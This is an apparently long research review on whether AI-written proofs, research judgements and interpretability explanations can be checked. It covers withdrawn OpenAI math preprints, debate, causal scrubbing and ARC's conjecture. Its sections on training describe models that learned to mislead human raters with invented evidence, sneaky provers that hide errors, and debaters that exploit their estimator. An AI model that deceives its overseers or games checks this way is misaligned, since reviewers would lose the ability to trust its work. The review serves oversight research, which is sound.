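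OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the best-known open problems in geometry.

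By 9 October, OpenAI had revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or replaced an outdated citation. Each withdrawn paper now includes an explanation of its gap.

The sign error resembles an obfuscated argument in some ways. A single wrong step invalidated a long technical proof, and a reader who checked a few steps at random would probably have missed it. But somebody found it within a day of the release, and OpenAI could then say exactly what was wrong. Sign errors are tedious to find but easy to recognise. Lean's kernel would have rejected a complete formal version of the argument, even if nobody had suspected that line.

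The error also spread to other papers, as in the example of the ten papers that shared one assumption. In this case the connection was explicit, because two of the manuscripts used a construction from the same line of work, so once the error was known, readers could tell which papers it affected. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about connections that nobody has written down.

Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn (0.4%), and 17 were either withdrawn or revised (2.4%). Neither figure estimates the error rate, because few of the papers can have had a careful reading in three days. If reviewers spent 12 hours on each, which is Leike's estimate for a machine-learning conference paper, the whole collection would take 8,664 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work. Research mathematics often takes longer than 12 hours per paper to review.

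The way the papers were selected is another reason for caution. OpenAI reported results on about one in eleven of the problems it gave the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 of the unsuccessful attempts looked like finished proofs and that screening before the release caught 99% of them. Thirty false proofs would still get through, and they would tend to be the ones whose errors were hardest to find. Very accurate screening can therefore still leave a noticeable share of errors among the released papers, especially if the same model, or a similar one, does the screening.

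Lean removes much of this uncertainty for the roughly 290 papers that came with Lean code, except where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. Readers of the other papers have to rely on the prose or formalise the argument themselves. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion."

Finding the remaining errors depends partly on mathematicians' willingness to look for them. An independent group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for this work, and that publishing over 700 papers at once was a show of power. 金融界 reports that the group urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and that Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted its statement. If reviewers stay away, even an easy-to-find mistake could go unnoticed for years.

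### A way to look for obfuscated proofs

All this evidence covers only errors that people were able to find. If some of the 722 manuscripts contained obfuscated arguments, those manuscripts would currently look the same as correct ones.

Barnes avoided this problem with the two water jets because she knew that the conclusion was false before she looked for the mistake. Proof checkers and AI-found counterexamples now let mathematicians know this about many more statements. Researchers could collect convincing informal proofs of statements known to be false, and measure how long experts, and copies of the model that wrote the proofs, take to find the mistakes. If they nearly always succeeded within a few days, that would be good evidence that errors in AI proofs are merely tedious to find. If they still hadn't found the mistake in a proof after months, there would be good reason to suspect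 that the proof was obfuscated.

Proposed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture would be a natural source of material for studying unnoticed errors. Mathematicians proposed many over the decades and found subtle errors in them. The July 2026 counterexample shows that every proof of the full conjecture contains a mistake, including any that nobody has examined closely.

A counterexample can also help to locate the mistake. A proof that every map of some kind can be undone makes a series of claims about an arbitrary map of that kind. A critic can substitute the counterexample and test the claims in order, and the first false one shows where the argument fails. This works only when she can calculate whether each claim holds for that map, but then she doesn't have to judge whether a long chain of reasoning is convincing. The honest debaters of 2020 could not do this, because knowing that the two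 jets reach equally far did not show them which step of the other argument to test.

Planting errors in correct proofs would be easier and could measure how careful reviewers are. But whoever plants an error knows where it is, so this would test ordinary trickery rather than obfuscation, in which even the author can't find the flaw.

### Judging research proposals

Mathematicians can expect to agree eventually about a sign error, but it is less clear what would count as an error in deciding which study is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge which AI safety studies are worth doing. Much AI safety research is among the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

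Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. One question was what research would help when defences against hidden instructions do well on tests but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

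Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that person's discussion pair had the same preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only for judgements researchers were very confident in, from 59% to 68%. This increase could also be due to chance, because there were only 76 such comparisons before the discussions and 65 after.

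For their test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. These pairs are unusually clear cases, and agreement on a typical pair would be much lower.

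The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. This is barely distinguishable from chance, since a model that guessed on 92 pairs would often score between 40% and 60%. The other models did no better than chance. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used little reasoning, which suggests that thinking longer helped it, but the other models didn't show the same consistent improvement. The models came out between about October 2025 and August 2026, when AI improved greatly at mathematics and coding, so greater general ability doesn't seem to lead to this kind of agreement. The contrast fits Leike's view that agents can do well at the measurable part of research, and it supports the worry of Bowkis and colleagues about the rest.

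Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. This criterion drove 42% of their explanations when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different ones. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test covered only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

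When given examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often picked up shallow rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could score better this way without judging research any better. A model trained on such preferences might just learn to please the people who supplied them.

A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. People had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion, while the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. This is a fair objection to treating the scores as the best either could do. Reviewers with a whole day might agree much more often, though more time wouldn't help if they disagree about what matters.

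The larger problem is that the test measures agreement rather than correctness. If a model prefers a proposal that the researchers reject, nobody can settle the matter by pointing to a mistaken step in its reasoning. Even if someone carried out both studies, people would still have to judge which result was more useful. It may be unclear whether a research proposal has a flaw at all, whereas an obfuscated argument does have one, even though nobody can find it.

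In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of a narrower skill, judging whether a proposed study's method is sound. They reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to the conference ICLR, labelled them with the soundness scores that reviewers had given the papers, and checked the reconstructions against the originals. Soundness is a better target than general preference, because a critic can often name the missing control or the biased comparison. But the labels still come from reviewers, so a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw that all of a paper's reviewers had missed.

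### Whether training hides errors

The errors in GPT-5's proofs arose by accident. Developers also train models to produce work that people approve of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this training to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice. Some direct evidence for this comes from 2024, with much weaker models than today's.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models with human feedback, the standard method of rewarding answers that people rate highly. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long passage and about 18 points for programming problems.

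The trained models had learned to select or invent evidence from the passage and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. Their programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that reviewers thought of, but failed on other inputs. All of these errors can be found. A reader can check an invented quotation against the passage, and a larger set of tests exposes a faulty program. Training had made the errors harder to catch in ten minutes, which is a problem for a developer who relies on quick human ratings. The study didn't show that people with enough time would miss them.

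In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues deliberately trained models to make errors in grade-school mathematics solutions harder or easier to catch. They found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. When the verifier accepted a solution, a "helpful" prover earned a reward if the solution was correct, and a "sneaky" prover earned one if it was incorrect.

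As training went on, people working under time limits got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So solutions that are easy for a small model to check are, to some extent, also easy for people to check, and developers can use this to make solutions clearer. But the sneaky solutions were short answers to school problems, and anyone who worked through the arithmetic would find the mistake, so this was ordinary trickery under time pressure.

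Prover-estimator debate is supposed to deal more effectively with a prover that hides its errors. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play it. They used small open models, starting with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion parameters). The models debated reading-comprehension questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. When a debate reached a simple claim, larger models judged it in place of a human, checking it several times and taking a majority vote.

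Training lasted up to 100 rounds. In each round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). For example, an estimator that gives 90% to a true claim scores 0.01. They updated the prover every fifth round, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

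The training didn't produce reliably truthful debates. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou conclude that this kind of training doesn't lead to the behaviour that the theory rewards, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

The result is a useful warning, because the theorem shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training will find it. But the experiment is weak evidence about larger models. The prover was updated only once every five rounds, at most 20 times in total. The game also differed from the one in the theorem, where the estimator gives a probability to every combination of subclaims and rewards the prover when those probabilities are inconsistent. Guan and Hou trained their estimator only to be accurate about the subclaims, so the experiment doesn't test the rewards that keep the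 prover from gaining by making obfuscated arguments.

Some of the failures were also easy to see in the transcripts. Before any training, a few debates seemed to achieve a perfect Brier score of zero. Guan and Hou looked more closely and found that the estimator had failed to give a valid probability, so there was nothing to score. Anyone reading only the average would have thought the estimator was better than it was.

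A person can read a passage of several thousand words in full and check every claim about it, so a dishonest prover can waste an opponent's time but can't rely on an argument too large to check. The same is true of the passages, programs and school problems in the 2024 experiments. To find out whether training produces obfuscated arguments, researchers would need tasks with known answers whose supporting arguments are too long for the checker to read. They would also have to give the critic enough time to show that the difficulty wasn't just due to a time limit.

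## Whether false explanations of neural networks pass the tests in use

Most interpretability researchers, unlike ARC's, look for explanations that people can follow. Some are labels for what activates a neuron, such as "song titles". Others describe what each piece does in a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly carries out some task.

To label a neuron, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In a method OpenAI published in 2023, a language model writes the label, then a model uses it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The label scores well if the predictions track the real activity. To find a circuit, researchers change the activity of parts of the network and watch the output. They might set a part's activity to zero, or patch it, which means replacing it with the part's activity on a different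 input. A circuit passes if removing it ruins the network's performance on the task and the circuit alone can still do the task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its internal steps. A wrong explanation might pass because the test is too weak, because several incompatible explanations fit everything the test measures, or because it contains a flaw that nobody can locate. Only the third case resembles the arguments in the 2020 debates.

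### Labels that fit only some texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to label neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated the same neuron described historical events and began with dates, while the top sentences from novels described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

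Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a neuron's list or were a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random samples, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The patterns therefore don't show that individual neurons have meanings. Neurons also averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

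This seems to happen because BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes with the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every label on several collections. The problem also affects circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites later work in which explanations looked faithful on the data used to find them but failed on other data.

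### Interventions that create what they seem to find

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a single direction can mislead researchers, even though patching looks like a stronger test than observation because it changes the network.

Suppose two neurons have activities (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first neuron distinguishes the prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. A researcher takes the direction that weights both neurons equally and patches its value from prompt A into prompt B. The activities sum to 1 on A and −1 on B, so the patch raises the sum on B by 2, adding 1 to each neuron. This changes B's activities from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second neuron is now active and changes the output, so the direction seems to carry the information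 that distinguishes the prompts, even though neither neuron normally passes that information to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a model completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. An automatic search found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. The search selects the direction that changes the output most when patched, so it can find a misleading one without anyone intending it. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that does carry this information, and confirmed it with further experiments.

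Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They thought the practical cases came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

Setting neurons to zero can mislead too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, the answer hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question,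 so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

### Causal scrubbing and errors that cancel

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a general test based on this kind of replacement. Redwood wanted a single score for a whole explanation, so that researchers would not have to rely on their own judgement each time.

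Suppose a network takes three numbers as input. One hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and the network outputs yes if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, part C and the third number don't affect the output.

1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activity with its activity on another random input for which the hypothesis gives A the same result. The input (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
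3. Do the same for B, using a separate random input.
4. Give C, and anything else that supposedly doesn't matter, its activity on an unrelated input.
5. If the hypothesis also describes steps inside A or B, make the same kinds of replacement there, working back towards the input.
6. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and measure its loss, or error. Repeat this many times and take the average.

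If the hypothesis is right, the replacements don't change the average loss. Redwood gives the result as a percentage, where 100% means the original loss and 0% means the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers.

The test showed that some explanations were incomplete. For a small network that decides whether brackets are balanced, a hypothesis with three detailed claims recovered 72% of the performance. Redwood also tested an account of induction, in which a model that has seen "AB" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%, while a version that allowed for several more paths through the network recovered 86%.

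But a false hypothesis can still get full marks. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a 2023 post, gives the example of a network that adds up four numbers and always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The hypothesis says that the network ignores the last number, which is false. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the last number at random. If the first three numbers are 4, 9 and 6, there are four equally likely cases:

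| Last number | Replacement | True total | Network's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| +1 | +1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%. The wrong replacements increase the error on some inputs and reduce it by the same amount on others. This can happen more easily when the network already makes mistakes, because a perfect network has no error to reduce.

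Checking inputs individually would expose the false hypothesis, because the original error is exactly 2 on every input. The post recommends this, and Redwood had begun to do it. In the comments, one reader defended averages because networks also contain random interference, and a test on every input would penalise an explanation for leaving that interference out. Another suggested choosing the worst replacement that the hypothesis allows. In this example, always replacing the last number with +1 would raise the average error to 3, so the hypothesis would fail.

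Redwood had proposed something similar, in which an adversary adds detail to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes. This resembles debate and has the same weakness, because the adversary has to find the missing detail. That is easy in the addition example, but a large network could have billions of possible interactions to consider.

Few other researchers adopted causal scrubbing. One of its developers later suggested that this was partly because it makes explanations look bad, and wrote that the results had led Redwood to give up interpretability. They doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher pointed out that the test had been useful for small networks, and that a published explanation of how one such network does modular arithmetic had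 passed it quite well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) has since brought causal scrubbing and several related methods into one mathematical theory.

### Several explanations that fit

Even a stricter test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, an average of 535.8 ways of assigning logic gates to the neurons fitted the neurons' activity. That makes 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

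They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose responses to interventions exactly matched each one. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

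More interventions sometimes rule out false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either neuron alone reproduces the network's outputs, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if someone sets A to 0 when the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit containing only A outputs 0. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit containing only B, which leaves the circuit with both. However, the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed every such test that Méloux and colleagues ran.

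Similar ambiguity occurs in real language models. Yavuz gave three small models questions with an intermediate step, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Replacing the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on a question about the first step often made a model give the intermediate answer, such as "France". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. Someone who had tested only one of those subsets could easily have mistaken it for the mechanism.

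Circuits with different connections can also work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The different connections therefore don't show that the models process rare words in a special way. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own rival circuits were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test each time whether different circuits work the same way.

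Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common test is too lenient. It keeps every connection leaving the chosen parts, even those the circuit is supposed to exclude. This made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. They say that many published circuits fail strict tests, citing *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which applied formal tests to six circuits from the literature.

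For some purposes, it may not matter which explanation is right. Wu and colleagues argued in their reply that an explanation is useful if it helps people predict and control a model. But a developer who wants to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations may have to choose, because two explanations that agree on every test so far could lead to different predictions there. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that there is still "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". They propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without specifying it.

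Critics can inspect every step of every explanation of the XOR network and still have no agreed reason to reject most of them. This differs from obfuscation, where the difficulty is finding a flawed step.

### How hard it is to find or check a circuit

Yavuz could try every subset because there were only 12 neurons. With 300 neurons there would be 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁹⁰. Cleverer methods can't always get around this. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many problems about circuits, such as finding the smallest one that can do the whole network's job, have no efficient general solution unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. Many of these problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is good enough, though some more modest ones are easier.

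Checking a circuit can be hard too. If someone claims that a circuit gives the same answers as the full network on every input, a single input on which they differ would refute the claim, and anyone could confirm it by running both. But finding that input might require an enormous search, and the circuit's author may have no better idea than a critic of where to look. This is close to an obfuscated argument. The hardness results concern the worst case, though, so they don't show how often researchers will find such a circuit in a trained network.

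Some researchers have responded by looking for weaker guarantees that are still useful. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that a circuit is stable, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers an automated search for circuits with provable guarantees. These help determine which parts belong in a circuit, but a person or an AI system could still misdescribe what those parts do.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

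Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested explanations in a different way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They took small networks whose task was to pick the largest of a few numbers, and used explanations of these networks to prove that they achieve at least a certain accuracy.

Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Suppose the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it. Roughly, a proof could check the attention for each pair of numbers and the copying for each number, which takes 64² + 64 checks, or 4,160. The proof would also need an allowance for everything the explanation leaves out.

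The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so errors can't cancel as they do in causal scrubbing. If the explanation is wrong, the proof becomes longer or guarantees less, but it never guarantees an accuracy the network doesn't have. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

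This method is sound, but good explanations may still do badly. A network contains many small effects that look like noise and mostly cancel out in practice. A proof that assumes the worst about each one may guarantee very little. Gross and colleagues identified this as a key obstacle.

The method has since helped compare published explanations. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied small networks trained to combine elements of a finite group, which earlier papers had explained in different ways. They couldn't get a useful accuracy guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. With their own fuller explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on one group. The weak guarantees for the rest could mean that the explanation is wrong for those networks or just that the proof underestimates their accuracy.

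### Explanations written by AI agents

AI agents can now propose explanations much faster than people can check them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 circuits whose workings were already known because other researchers had built the networks from short computer programs. An agent observed the activity of each part of a circuit, proposed a role for that part and designed an intervention to test the proposal.

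The best score for choosing the right type of role for each part was 79%, though there were only five types and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The best score for identifying a circuit's overall task was 83%, and for written descriptions of what each part does it was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with a hypothesis that fitted their observations. They more often went wrong later, by designing incomplete tests, writing code that failed or never settling on a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

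For ordinary networks, there is no known correct explanation to check against. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human experts. The agent did fairly well, but this is weak evidence that its explanations were right, because the model behind it seemed to have memorised at least one of the published results and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that used a fixed set of experimental results, without designing any experiments, did about as well.

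Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one part of a model as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that it gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that reproduced the published label would have scored better than one that noticed the problem.

They suggest instead checking whether parts with the same described role are interchangeable. This needs no human answer and would catch an agent that groups unrelated parts together. But two parts can be interchangeable even if the agent has given both the same wrong description, so the test would have to be one of several.

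### Flaws that nobody can locate

Almost all the false explanations that researchers have reported failed as soon as someone used a better test. A second collection of text exposed the false explanation of the BERT neuron, and activity from other questions exposed the one for the neurons that seemed to be about capitals. Critics needed to think of the right test, but they didn't need more computing power than the explanation's author had.

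Redwood's account of the bracket network comes closest to the 2020 problem. The account recovered only 72% of the network's performance, so the researchers knew that something was wrong. They thought they might have missed some paths through the network or slightly misidentified the features it uses, but they couldn't say exactly where the account failed. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in much the same position. But anyone could tell from the low score that the bracket account was flawed, while the judge in a debate has no such sign that the argument is wrong.

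A false explanation is obfuscated only if it scores well and contains a flaw that no equally able critic could find. False explanations can score well when their errors cancel, and the hardness results suggest that some flaws could be very hard to find. Nobody has yet shown both in one explanation of a trained network. Existing experiments could easily have missed such a case, because they mostly use explanations small enough to check in full. For example, the circuits that Khan and colleagues gave their agents had an average of two parts.

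## Whether every striking behaviour of a network has a checkable explanation

Even a perfect test for explanations would be of little use if some of a network's behaviour had no explanation short enough to write down. ARC's approach depends on such short explanations existing. Its researchers have stated part of this belief as a mathematical conjecture, which is among the most precise claims about checkable arguments outside debate.

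The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians are confident that it does. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead, Gowers's principle implies that there would be a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this idea to neural networks. A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights would, so some structure in its weights should account for the difference. As in ARC's other work, the explanation can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof.

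### The conjecture

ARC's 2023 conjecture concerns reversible circuits. Every gate in these logic circuits has an inverse, so no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit takes in and returns 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

According to the conjecture, there is a program V, the verifier, that reads a circuit and a string of advice and then accepts or rejects. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It also satisfies two conditions:

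- For every circuit that has property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. Computer scientists conjecture that a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings of 3n bits. If it does, each input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, because 2n bits are left to vary, so the probability that none of them gives such an output is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or about e^(−2ⁿ). When n is 10, there are about a million inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance, so about 1,024 of them would be expected to give an output ending in ten zeros. The probability that none does is about e^(−1024), or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

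That chance is still too large to rule out luck, because there are so many circuits. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, with each gate chosen from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 10, the choice of gates alone gives more than e^10,000 circuits, so some would have property P by chance. But as n increases, the chance that a given circuit has the property shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20, there are at most about e^160,000 circuits, each with a chance of about e^(−1,048,576), so we would not expect even one to have property P by luck.

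Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones, so no such input produces the forbidden ending. The reason is obvious from the circuit's structure. The conjecture is in effect that every circuit with property P has some structure that short advice can identify.

ARC had to discard simpler versions. It first considered circuits with a single output bit, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But V could then run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s, without using any advice. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on almost every input, so a constant output would not be surprising. ARC would revise the statement again if someone found another such trick.

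### Why 99% and not 100%

It is easy to prove that a circuit lacks property P by showing an input that ends in n zeros and gives an output that does too. Anyone can run the circuit to confirm it. Proving that a circuit has the property is harder, because one has to rule out all 2²ⁿ inputs. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has one. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

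Suppose V never accepted a circuit that lacks property P. The advice would then certify that a circuit has P, so deciding P would be in NP. But deciding P is as hard as any problem in coNP. To see why, take an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z starts as all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's post states this last equivalence the wrong way round, but the argument still works.) Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete, so such a V would imply NP = coNP.

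ARC also believes that the classes differ, so it expects V to accept some circuits that lack property P. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only the middle n bits of the input then affect how the output ends. When n is 10, this gives 1,024 cases, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, and the probability that they all miss is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the 37% of these circuits that have no hits. If nothing visible distinguishes them from the other 63%, V must accept those too, because the untouched bits are the only structure that the advice can describe. Very few random circuits have this structure, so the 99% condition can still hold.

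When V accepts, the circuit has some structure that makes property P plausible, but it may not have P. This is a much weaker guarantee than Lean's kernel provides.

### Whether anyone has settled it

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and either would be very hard. If NP and coNP were the same, a perfect V would exist and the conjecture would be true, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ. The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that this would also prove P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. It still hopes to find a particular V that seems to work.

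There is little direct evidence. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reported that when the team generated small circuits with property P, they could immediately see why the circuits had it. The question is whether this also holds for large circuits, where ARC's case rests mainly on Gowers's intuition. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and the amplification post takes the same view. The post shows that, under a further assumption, the conjecture would imply a stronger version of itself, in which the share of circuits without property P that V wrongly accepts can be made as small as one likes, though V might take far longer to run. Jacob Hilton of ARC found the stronger version plausible too.

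One reader objected that most true statements about computations have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true." For example, someone might run an arbitrary simple program for 15,000 steps and find that it hasn't stopped. ARC answered that such facts aren't surprising enough to need a reason. If each possibility takes ten bits to specify and has a 1% chance, there are 1,024 possibilities, and about ten of them will happen by luck. The principle applies only to coincidences that are far too unlikely to be explained by the number of candidates. This answers the objection to the general principle, but it doesn't show that the reason always fits into advice of polynomial length.

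### Advice that exists but nobody can find

The conjecture limits the verifier's time and the length of the advice, as the debate theorems do for their judges and arguments. Unlike those theorems, it doesn't limit the time needed to produce the advice, which only has to exist. Finding it could take longer than the age of the universe.

Scrambled circuits, which ARC had already discussed in 2022, are an example. If someone scrambles the circuit that flips every bit, the result still has property P. Good advice exists, since the scrambler could supply the original circuit and the random numbers used to scramble it. V could then repeat the scrambling and compare the results. Someone who has only the scrambled circuit may have no practical way to find this advice.

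The conjecture also gives only limited protection against misleading advice. No advice works on 99% of random circuits, so an adversary can do nothing with them. But an adversary who can choose the circuit might pick one of the unlucky 63% described above and supply accurate advice about its untouched bits. V would then accept, even though the circuit lacks property P. A trained network is very different from a random circuit, so the 99% condition offers no direct assurance about it.

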